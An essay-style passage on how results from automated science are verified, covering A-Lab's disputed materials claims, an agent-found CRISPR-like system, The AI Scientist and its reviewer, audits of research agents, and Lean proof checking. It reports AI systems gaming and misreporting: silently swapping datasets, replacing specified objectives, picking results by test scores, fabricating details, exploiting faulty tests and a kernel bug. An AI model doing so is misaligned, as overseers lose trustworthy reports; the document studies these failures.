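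The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. The team took entries marked "theoretical", which meant they were absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a standard catalogue of known crystals. They kept materials that calculations placed at or very near stability, and dropped those with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements. They also removed compositions that appeared in a reference handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 should survive in open air, and the team picked those among the 146 with readily available ingredients. A program did most of the filtering, but people set its thresholds and made the final selection.

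For each target, a machine-learning model searched 33,343 published syntheses for similar materials and used their recipes to propose up to five sets of ingredients, much as a chemist would. A second model proposed the furnace temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it for eight minutes in an X-ray diffractometer. People refilled the powders, cleaned the sample holders and could step in to fix faults.

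Software then identified what the robots had made. A neural network estimated which crystalline substances were in the sample and how much of each. A second program fitted the X-ray pattern in more detail to confirm the answer. If the target made up more than half of the product, A-Lab recorded a success. If not, another algorithm worked out which reactions had interfered and tried new ingredients or temperatures. Attempts to make one calcium iron phosphate kept stalling at two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further. The algorithm found a route that avoided them, and the yield rose by about 70%.

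The X-ray analysis thus steered the experiments and also judged the results, just as the evaluator does in AlphaEvolve.

Over 17 days, A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. The team reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. People then reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which brought the total to 43.

### How an X-ray pattern can fit the wrong compound

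When X-rays strike a crystal, they reflect off its layers of atoms. At most angles the reflections cancel out, but at some angles they reinforce one another and give a peak. By Bragg's law, this happens when nλ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between layers, θ the angle and n a whole number. The positions of the peaks show the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. In a powder, tiny crystals point in every direction, which reduces a three-dimensional structure to a one-dimensional pattern of peaks, so different structures can give the same pattern.

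Chemists usually analyse the diffraction pattern with Rietveld refinement. They guess a structure, calculate its pattern and adjust details such as the spacing of the atoms until the mismatch with the observed pattern is as small as possible. The mismatch is the sum Σ wᵢ(observedᵢ − calculatedᵢ)² over all the points, where the weights wᵢ give more influence to the more precise points. A small mismatch means that the guessed structure could have produced the pattern, but it doesn't rule out structures that nobody tried.

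Disorder can lead to errors in identifying a crystal. Suppose a crystal contains equal amounts of two metals. They might alternate like the squares of a chessboard, or each position might hold either metal at random. X-rays average over a huge number of positions, so the random crystal gives the same peaks as one with an identical, average atom at every position. The alternating crystal has a longer repeating unit, which adds some extra peaks, and these are the evidence that the metals alternate.

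The strength of the extra peaks depends on how much the two metals differ in their number of electrons. Manganese and iron, for example, differ by only one, so the peaks can be too faint to see. Both structures then fit the data, and the ordered one may even fit slightly better because its lower symmetry gives the software more numbers to adjust. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, the main critique of A-Lab, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) advise choosing the more symmetric structure when the fits are about equally good.

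A mixture of known compounds can also be mistaken for a new material. A chemist who heats X, Y and Z together to make XYZ may get XY and YZ, or some leftover ingredients, and their combined peaks can resemble those of XYZ. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material has to test for these more ordinary explanations and rule them out. Looking only for signs of the target is not enough when so many compounds are already known.

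### The critique and the correction

The paper came out on 29 November 2023. Soon afterwards Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted serious objections to it on X. Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December with more data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt" that a human could produce a better refinement. He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what people could do outside it.

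By then Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, had offered to work with Palgrave on a full analysis. Their group examined all 43 products and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds that A-Lab had misidentified as new ordered ones. In other cases, a known compound or a mixture of known compounds matched the diffraction pattern better than the target did. A-Lab had identified a smaller number of products correctly, but chemists already knew of them. Three of those were published only after the crystal catalogue's data had been copied for DeepMind's predictions.

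Leeman and colleagues found much of the engineering impressive, including the robots and the choice of recipes. So did Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University whom Chemistry World asked for an outside opinion. She noted that many of A-Lab's different products had identical diffraction patterns. The laboratory had made several variants of one compound by swapping some atoms for others, and the software counted each variant as new because its composition differed. Until software can handle such substitutions, she said, a knowledgeable person has to work out what the robots made.

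Szymanski and colleagues published a formal *Author Correction* in 2026. They removed one compound that had slipped into the training data, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, upholding 36 of the 40 and classing the other four as inconclusive because X-rays alone could not separate the target from other known substances. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%. Reviewers for the journal assessed the new analysis. Szymanski and colleagues also wrote that readers had misunderstood their claim of novelty, and that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

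The corrected paper also acknowledges that, for many of the targets, the same or closely related compositions had already been reported experimentally. But a summary line in the copy on PubMed Central, a public archive, still contains the old claim that A-Lab produced 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

### What the two sides still dispute

The two sides are now fairly close on novelty. Leeman and colleagues believe that none of the materials was new when the paper appeared, and the corrected paper claims only that they were new to the laboratory.

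The two groups disagree much more about whether A-Lab identified its products correctly. The critics think it misidentified the large majority, while its own team counts 36 of 40 as correct. Some of this gap comes from the definition of success, so the groups could agree on what a synthesis produced and still disagree on whether it succeeded. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it gives the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form. The critics think the disordered form is often the compound that was already known.

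Different definitions explain only part of the dispute. The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the same X-ray data. Szymanski and colleagues report that in each of the 36 cases, the pattern fits satisfactorily only if the target is part of the mixture. Leeman and colleagues found that known substances alone explained some of the patterns better. More analysis of the same data may never settle this. Chemists could measure which elements the samples contain, but many of the samples are mixtures, for which most such methods give only an average. The clearest way to settle the disagreement would be to make purer samples and examine them with several instruments. A-Lab's own team suggests adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future platforms.

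Szymanski and colleagues call their automated check generally reliable at finding the main substance in a sample, which is all it needs to do to choose the next recipe. Leeman and colleagues say automated refinement is not yet reliable, but they are judging it as proof of a discovery. Both could be right, because a check that is good enough to guide a search may still be too weak to support announcing a discovery.

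### A delegated check and a human definition

Software identified each powder. Even by the team's own count, it counted four inconclusive cases as successes. That would be a decent record for a screening tool if a chemist then checked its results. According to the corrected paper, people did analyse a pattern by hand when the automated fit was poor. But this rule could not catch a good fit to the wrong structure, which is the error that disorder tends to produce.

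People, not A-Lab, decided that a material counted as "new" if it was in the Materials Project but not in the crystal catalogue or two other sources. Leeman and colleagues point out that the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, since its calculations need a definite atom in every position, and that the catalogue omits many known disordered compounds. A perfectly ordered version of a familiar disordered material could therefore count as new. Even if better pattern-fitting had let A-Lab identify every powder correctly, its team could still have announced known materials as discoveries. Adam's incomplete database had caused the same mistake on a smaller scale.

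Both errors came from the assumption of perfect order in the Materials Project's data. The database supplied both the list of targets and the crystal structures that the software used to simulate each target's expected pattern. Although the powders themselves were independent of the database, A-Lab's interpretation of them depended on it.

People made the novelty error, and people approved the work, since the team signed the paper and *Nature*'s reviewers passed it. The case therefore does not simply show a machine taking over verification and people losing control. The later critics succeeded because they knew the chemistry of disorder and asked what else the powder could be. The team had also published its X-ray data, so the critics could check the claims without making any samples.

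Checking still took far longer than the research. A-Lab's campaign lasted 17 days. The critique, a 29-page article by seven researchers, appeared 99 days after the original paper, long enough for A-Lab to have run five more campaigns. The formal correction took more than two years. Palgrave had warned attentive readers early, but anyone who read only the journal article would have seen the original claim until the correction appeared. This delay is tolerable for one paper about oxides, but it would have been a bigger problem if other automated laboratories had been using the 41 compounds as a starting point.

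### Language models enter the laboratory

At A-Lab, people chose which materials to make and algorithms chose the recipes. In newer laboratories, language models make more of the choices. Fei and Rendy, two of A-Lab's lead authors, later ran the Berkeley search for lithium chlorides, in which agents designed most of the samples. The search used an 80% threshold for the right crystal structure, which was stricter than A-Lab's requirement that half of a product be the target.

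Anthropic went further in biology, announcing the first result from its own molecular biology laboratory in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how the team gave its AI model, Claude, a single research brief to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people for review.

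The result Anthropic announced came from a side investigation. An agent was reading raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as odd repeats in DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

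Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary search program would not notice such an anomaly, because people have to tell it in advance which features to look for. Adam had the same limitation. People chose the area of research for Claude's agents, but because the agents did not have this limitation, one of them chose what to investigate within it.

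Anthropic's own scientists did the laboratory tests and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team had not yet shown that the enzyme has any activity, including on these RNAs, and did not know what the whole system is for.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The title makes several claims that need different checks. The repeats are the easiest to check, because anyone with the DNA sequence can look for them. Finding the RNAs took laboratory work, and finding out what the system is for will take much more. Some biologists objected to the word "discovery" for this reason. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI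 made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

The word "novel" also caused a dispute within days. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that an expert at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched his team's work, which they had been sharing with Claude. *Media Monitor* (2026) names him as the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre. He wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations. The company denied it, and he said he would stop using Claude.

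As with A-Lab, experiments could not settle who was first. The agent searched the literature before it filed its report, but a literature search does not cover other laboratories' unpublished findings. Human researchers have the same problem, though they can ask around in their field if they have time and know whom to ask.

The records offer some help in explaining how the finding came about. Yoon and colleagues used the session transcripts to trace it to the agent's direct reading of the DNA. But the campaign used 215.6 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Reading that many tokens of ordinary prose would take one person about five years of full-time work. Adam's log was also enormous, but its tree structure let a reader go straight from a conclusion to the measurements behind it. Anthropic's reviewers had a manageable 19 reports to read, but these would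 not have included a promising lead that the agents dismissed.

### The price of an experiment

Physical tests are expensive, which helps people keep control of research. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) describes tests in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative. In the future it envisions, AI keeps reviewing hypotheses against the accumulating results, and scientists choose which experiments to pursue. As long as laboratory time is scarce, someone has to choose which few of the many hypotheses an AI system can produce are worth testing, and that choice is a natural control point.

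Cheaper experiments weaken this barrier. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic tested whether its models could design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. The company set the task and the models designed the proteins. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside laboratories tested the proteins, so Anthropic did not judge its own models' work. One of them, Adaptyv, found that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. Adaptyv and Anthropic released the protein sequences and experimental data for others to examine.

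Adaptyv's automated laboratory runs tests many times faster and more cheaply than scientists with pipettes can, and both people and AI agents can order tests through its programming interface. An agent with access and a budget could order its own experiments. Whoever sets that budget would still control how many tests the agent orders, but would no longer have to check the purpose of each one.

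## The AI Scientist and what its papers conceal

In machine learning, an experiment is usually a computer program. A system that can write and run programs can therefore go from an idea to a finished paper without lab equipment or a person to restock materials. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with university researchers in Britain and Canada, was one of the first systems to do this. It writes its own papers, so people who check its work by reading them see only what it included.

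### From an idea to a manuscript

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes two versions of the AI Scientist. The first starts from a working program that people wrote, such as code that trains a small language model, and looks for changes worth testing. The second needs only a theme and writes its own code. Both work in four phases.

1. Ideas. A language model proposes research directions within a subfield that the user names. Each comes with a title, a hypothesis and a plan for experiments. The system searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers, and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
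2. Experiments. The system writes code, runs it and keeps notes. The second version makes many attempts in parallel. It first gets a basic program running, then tunes the settings, then runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. After each stage a language model picks the most promising attempt, and the next stage builds on it.
3. Writing. A language model condenses the notes into a summary, and the system turns the summary and plots into a paper in the usual conference format.
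4. Review. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection.

The second version used OpenAI's o3 for ideas, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for most of the code, and two other OpenAI models to inspect figures and review papers. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so a system built on current models would probably make fewer mistakes. Each paper took between a few hours and 15 hours to produce.

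The system sets part of its own objective during the second phase, where users are unlikely to notice it. Yamada, Lange and colleagues' *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a longer version of the paper, explains that the language model defines the measures of success itself, right after it chooses an idea. The main experiments begin once the code beats a baseline on those measures. A model that checks the code for problems also has instructions not to criticize weak statistics, on the grounds that a later step will deal with them.

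### What people still did

In 2025 the team tested the second version by submitting three of its papers to human reviewers at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects disappointing results in deep learning. Its organizers agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

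People set the theme by choosing the workshop. For one of the papers, they also steered the system towards practical fields such as agriculture and public health, and gave it real datasets, including one on crop pests.

The team then filtered the output at every stage. According to Yamada and colleagues, the system generated 161 ideas, of which people kept three. These led to 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts, from which people kept one attempt and one draft per paper. One submission was the best of 24 drafts. The team checked that the ideas suited the workshop, that the code ran and actually tested the hypothesis, and that the drafts had no broken citations or duplicated figures, but nobody edited the text.

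Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with many others, at a greater total cost. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system wrote the papers on its own, but much weaker evidence that it could do without people. Someone still had to pick out three presentable papers, and checking that the code matched the hypothesis was verification. Readers of the three papers could not have known about this selection and checking, though the team later published the numbers.

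One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned. Sakana AI notes that the paper scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of every three average submissions would be accepted. The AI Scientist had one of three accepted, even after people had picked its best work. The team's researchers also reviewed the papers and agreed that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

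### Three errors in one paper

Yamada and colleagues also examined in detail a paper written by the first version of the system. The paper proposed a change to a diffusion model, a program that learns to generate data by removing noise. Its main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly, but other parts of the paper were wrong.

The paper named the wrong graphics chip because the system had no information about the hardware it was running on and generated a false answer. A subtler flaw was in the code. The new method was meant to process an enlarged version of the input, but it used only two of the enlarged version's dimensions, the same number as in the original input. The paper also described a change in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower was better.

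A careful reader could spot the last of these from the paper alone. Finding the other two requires the code or knowledge of the machine. The Automated Reviewer rightly flagged the enlargement step as needing more detail, but it had no code to check.

Such errors can also make a result look better than it is. When the first version worked on language models, it often let information about upcoming text leak into the model that was supposed to predict that text, so the model's impressive scores were not a valid measure of how well it predicted.

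### The Automated Reviewer

The Automated Reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini to read the text of a paper and write five independent reviews, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. The model then acts as a senior reviewer and combines the reviews into one decision. Lu and colleagues tested it on ICLR papers that they knew had been accepted or rejected, including papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training.

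To compare it with people, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Treating one committee's decisions as correct gives an error rate for the other.

On this comparison, the Automated Reviewer and the human committee both have a balanced accuracy of 0.66, which is the average of the success rates on papers that deserve acceptance and papers that do not. But they make opposite mistakes. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected papers from 2025 and missed 17% of the accepted ones. The human committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee had rejected and missed 52% of those it had accepted.

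Averaging hides this difference, which matters a great deal when most submissions are poor. Suppose that a fraction *p* of submissions deserve acceptance, and that a reviewer misses a fraction *m* of those and wrongly accepts a fraction *w* of the rest. The share of its acceptances that are right is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w]

With 1,000 submissions, of which 100 deserve acceptance, the results are as follows.

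| | Automated Reviewer | Human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving papers accepted | 83 | 48 |
| Undeserving papers accepted | 468 | 153 |
| Share of acceptances that are right | 15% | 24% |
| Deserving papers rejected | 17 | 52 |

If only 10% of submissions deserve acceptance, an acceptance from the Automated Reviewer is weak evidence that a paper is good. Its rejections are more useful, since fewer than 4% of them are mistaken. If 32% of submissions deserved acceptance, as at the ICLR main conference, 43% of the machine's acceptances would be correct, compared with 57% of human reviewers' acceptances. The 10% rate is probably closer to what people would face when they most want an automated reviewer, with a system producing papers at $10 to $15 each, as the first version did.

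This leniency depends on the prompt. Yamada and colleagues tried adding an instruction to reject papers when unsure. The reviewer then accepted only 18% of the papers that had been rejected and missed 41% of those that had been accepted. In the example above, about 27% of its acceptances would then be right. That is slightly better than the human committee, though the margins of error are around ten percentage points. The team saw no meaningful overall improvement and kept the lenient version. One sentence in the prompt therefore changes how many bad papers get through, so whoever writes it is specifying an objective.

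All these figures treat acceptance as the ground truth, though it is only a proxy. In the NeurIPS experiment, the second committee rejected 107 of the 206 papers that the first had accepted, so the human "error rate" mostly measures how often committees disagree. The human figures also come from NeurIPS papers and the machine's from ICLR papers, as the team acknowledges. More importantly, a committee can accept a paper whose results are false, because reviewers rarely rerun the experiments. The Automated Reviewer had even less information, since it read the final text without seeing logs or searching the literature.

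Fabricated results are a particular problem for such a reviewer. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit called FabScore, which found that 21.2% of the claims in AI-generated papers were fabricated and that AI reviewers missed 86.2% of these. At those rates, AI reviewers would miss about 183 fabrications in every 1,000 claims.

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to argue that The AI Scientist's papers improve with better underlying models. The research may well improve, but newer models also write more convincingly, and a reviewer that sees only the text cannot easily tell better research from better writing.

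### A controlled audit

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for hidden failures in the second version of The AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that writes papers. The models inside these systems might have read about any well-known dataset during training, so the researchers invented a task. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a secret rule. A rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for learning the rule from examples.

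Luo and colleagues controlled the rules and the data, so they knew what an honest result should look like. They tested for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, reporting only flattering measures, and selecting results by their test scores.

In the first test, The AI Scientist had to choose four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and were listed in random order under meaningless names. Without further information, it spread its choices fairly evenly, with 18% in the easiest of five groups. When the list also showed the best score so far on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, that share rose to 47%. The figures come from research plans, only about a third of which named specific datasets, and the system never ran the experiments. The choice may also not have been self-serving, because a high existing score is hard to beat. Still, strong results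 on easy datasets would give readers too good an impression of a method.

Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, and it showed no preference for easy ones.

To check whether the systems trained on test data, the researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so a legitimate method should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and reported a perfect score three times. It had replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or with artificial data it had made, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

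Luo and colleagues also did not find that the systems picked flattering measures. They supplied two equally valid measures and arranged the test data so that one would look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which measure came first in the instructions. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist replaced the objective people had specified, using neither measure and reporting something else, such as a standard score from other research.

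The clearest failure was in how the systems selected results. Researchers are supposed to use test data once, at the end. If they try many methods on the test data and report the best one, some of its score is luck, as it was for the top candidates in the battery search. To see whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed their test scores while leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiment.

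Before the switch, The AI Scientist chose the top-ranked experiment 82% of the time and never chose the bottom-ranked one. Afterwards, it chose the top one 31.5% of the time and the bottom one 49%. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less, with its choice of the top experiment falling from 78.5% to 43.5%. A reader could not notice the change, because a paper about the chosen experiment looks the same however the system chose it.

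### What the logs add

Luo and colleagues then measured how much access to the trace logs and code helps in detecting these failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and asked an auditor to identify the flawed ones. The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The biggest gain was in detecting the use of test data in training, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%.

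The auditor was a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the flaws were artificial. For example, neither system had trained on test data, so the researchers edited the code to do so and changed the logs to match. An expert with time to read everything might do better than this model, and so might a newer model.

Even with the logs, the auditor missed 22% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The auditor can therefore help choose which papers a person should look at first, but it is not accurate enough to decide which ones to believe.

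An audit like this is possible only if developers release the records. Ding and colleagues checked what was publicly available for 24 research systems and found code for 20 (83%) and prompts for 17 (71%), but random seeds or execution traces for only nine (38%). Seeds are the numbers that fix a program's random choices, so without them a rerun may give a different result. Developers disclosed how the reported results were selected for 16 systems (67%), and described checking whether the ideas were new for nine (38%).

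The Ding team did not test whether the released code runs. In a sample of ten systems, the second reader, who agreed with only half of the autonomy labels, agreed with 90% of the labels for released material but only 60% of those for novelty checks and for selection. The gap between the release rates for code and for traces is therefore fairly reliable, while the other rates are less reliable. Both versions of The AI Scientist come with code, prompts and traces, and its flaws are well documented partly because its developers were more open than most.

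### A ladder of evidence

Ding and colleagues also rank the signals that can confirm a result in eight tiers, from strongest to weakest. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical measurements. The bottom three tiers contain human judgment, weak signals and, lastly, a model's opinion.

The Automated Reviewer's judgment is the weakest evidence that the system's results were sound. The workshop reviewers' judgment is only slightly stronger, so passing peer review did not settle the question. The AI Scientist produced stronger evidence during its research, because its code either ran or failed and its methods received measurable scores. But a language model chose the data, the measures and the results to report, and readers saw only the finished paper.

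A high rung on the ladder doesn't guarantee that a signal is reliable either. The ladder ranks signals by how independent they are of the model's own judgment, but even an independent signal can measure the wrong thing. The faulty tests that the AI CUDA Engineer exploited were executable, for example, and A-Lab's X-ray patterns were physical measurements.

### Systems with built-in audits

Developers have started building verification into newer systems. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presents an experimental prototype from Google that must link every claim in a paper to the evidence for it. Its project page, *ScientistOne*, describes a "claim verifier" that compares each statement in a draft with its declared source before the system produces the final version. A separate audit then compares the finished paper with the code, the evaluator's output and the bibliography.

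The team ran this audit on 60 papers from four systems. The summary of *Scientist One* reports that every comparison system had at least one failure. In the prototype's own papers, the audit found no invented references among 337 and verified all 12 scores. This is an improvement on papers with made-up hardware and silently replaced datasets. However, the same team designed both the system and the audit, and built the system to meet the audit's standard. Charles Ofria's digital organisms passed their test for a similar reason. An outside audit with different checks would be more convincing. A chain of evidence also shows only that a number came from an experiment, so a faithful report of a poorly designed experiment could still pass.

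Other teams divide the work between scripts and models. *XScientist* (2026) describes scripted checks for problems such as placeholder citations, arithmetic errors and claims too strong for the evidence. Anyone can rerun these checks and get the same answer. The system also records every repair to a manuscript, because "a fluent rewrite can hide evidence loss".

Scripts are dependable, but *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that they catch only what their author wrote them to catch. *VeriLoop* gives examples of errors they miss, including a wrong statistical formula and an unsupported claim about causes. Both papers therefore describe systems that add a second language model as an auditor. One of these systems, CrossAudit, requires the auditor to come from a different company than the model that did the work, and it will not start if the user has named the same company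 for both. This makes the two models less likely to share blind spots, though models from different companies can still make similar mistakes.

### How much can be recovered later

The AI Scientist's record supports the view that verification is the worst step for people to lose. Its users had handed over the specific question, the measures of success and the experiments, but they kept a good deal of control because they inspected the code and drafts before submitting anything. Luo and colleagues' work also supports this view. They told the systems which data and measures to use, but the systems sometimes used others without reporting it, so even when people make a decision themselves, someone has to check that the system followed it.

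A good reply is that people can often get verification back. If the code, data and logs survive, anyone can audit an experiment or run it again a year later. This is especially practical in machine learning. The AI Scientist limited each experimental attempt to an hour or two, whereas settling the dispute over A-Lab would have taken new samples and other instruments. The rise from 51% to 74% in Luo and colleagues' audit shows that people can recover from the records some of what the paper leaves out. It is harder to see how anyone would recover a question that a system never generated, because the logs would not contain it.

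A rerun can expose an invented number or a lucky one, but it may not reveal why a system got its result. If a system scored 100% on artificial data it had created, a rerun would produce 100% again, and someone would have to read the code to find the reason.

Logs also can't expose every kind of misreporting. *RIDAR* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring research agents, classifies misreporting by what the records can prove. If a paper misdescribes work that the agent did, the log contradicts it. If a paper reports work that the agent never did, the log has no trace of that work. A paper can also exaggerate how general or certain a result is in ways that the records "neither support nor contradict". An auditor can catch the first two by comparing the paper with the records, but catching the third requires someone who knows the field.

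The volume of records is another obstacle. The three workshop papers came from 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts, which a team with one deadline can review. But when a paper costs $10 to $15 to produce, a few hours of an expert's time would cost far more than the research, so people would leave most logs unread or have another model read them.

Somebody also has to decide that an audit is necessary. *Agon* (2026) describes a research system that ran for 22 rounds with one agent acting as scientist, another writing code and none checking their work. The scientist agent had recorded that no audit was needed. By then the system had spent $579 and produced 19 sets of valid results, along with 19 others that had a success rate of zero and that nobody had investigated. The developers added an auditor after a person noticed a failure that the system had missed. The new auditor found problems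 in every audit, which could mean that the work was always flawed or that the auditor would find problems in any work.

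## Mathematics checked by computer

Mathematics is the field where people can most safely leave verification to a machine, because a complete formal proof contains everything a checker needs. By contrast, A-Lab's X-ray patterns could fit the wrong crystal, and readers of The AI Scientist's papers could not see how the system had chosen its results. People still have to make sure that the theorem the computer checked is the one they meant, and the AI proofs of autumn 2026 show that this can take much longer than checking the proof.

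### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people normally leave the checking to a program called a proof checker. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its users share Mathlib, a library of over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

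Lean treats a statement as a data type and a proof as an object of that type. Suppose *p* is a proof that a particular number is divisible by 4, and *f* is a proof that any number divisible by 4 is even. Then *f* works like a function that takes *p* and returns *f*(*p*), a proof that the number is even. If *p* proved instead that the number was divisible by 3, the types would not match and Lean would reject the step. A long proof consists of many such steps nested inside one another.

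The kernel is the small part of Lean that does this final check. The rest of the software, including any AI system that searches for proofs, only produces candidates for the kernel to check, so its errors do no harm. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, given the definitions it uses. Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem. Most proofs use only three standard ones, and any other axiom on the list means that the author assumed something or left a gap.

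A valid proof also stays valid no matter how many attempts failed before it. Reporting only the successful attempt therefore does not weaken the proof, whereas selective reporting did weaken The AI Scientist's results.

Translating ordinary mathematics into this form used to be slow. Formalizing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

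### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. Lean and an independent checker, nanoda, both accepted the proof, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Nanoda did make that check, but the version in use had a different bug, which its developers had only just fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the second bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported a minimal example.

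Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. De Moura answers that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs at once, which is much harder to arrange than one.

Lean's developers then added a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software used to build con-leche could still contain bugs, so the team also made a version in another programming language. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

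*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that anyone who accepts an AI proof must trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the version of Lean and the engineers who wrote the kernel. The Collatz episode supports the worry about the kernel. But nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks the finished proof however the model found it. A mistake in translating the statement is much more dangerous than one in translating the proof, which usually just makes the proof fail.

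### A slightly wrong statement

By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how easily someone can misstate this theorem. A plausible version is that the equation has no solutions in the natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false.

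| Conditions in the formal statement | What it means | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* are natural numbers; *n* ≥ 3 | A false claim, because of the zeros | No valid proof exists |
| As above, with *a*, *b*, *c* > 0 | Fermat's Last Theorem | A very long proof passes |
| As above, but with *a*, *b*, *c* < 0 | A claim about nothing, since no natural number is negative | A very short proof passes |
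| *a*, *b*, *c* > 0, but *n* = 3 only | A special case that mathematicians have known for centuries | A much easier proof passes |

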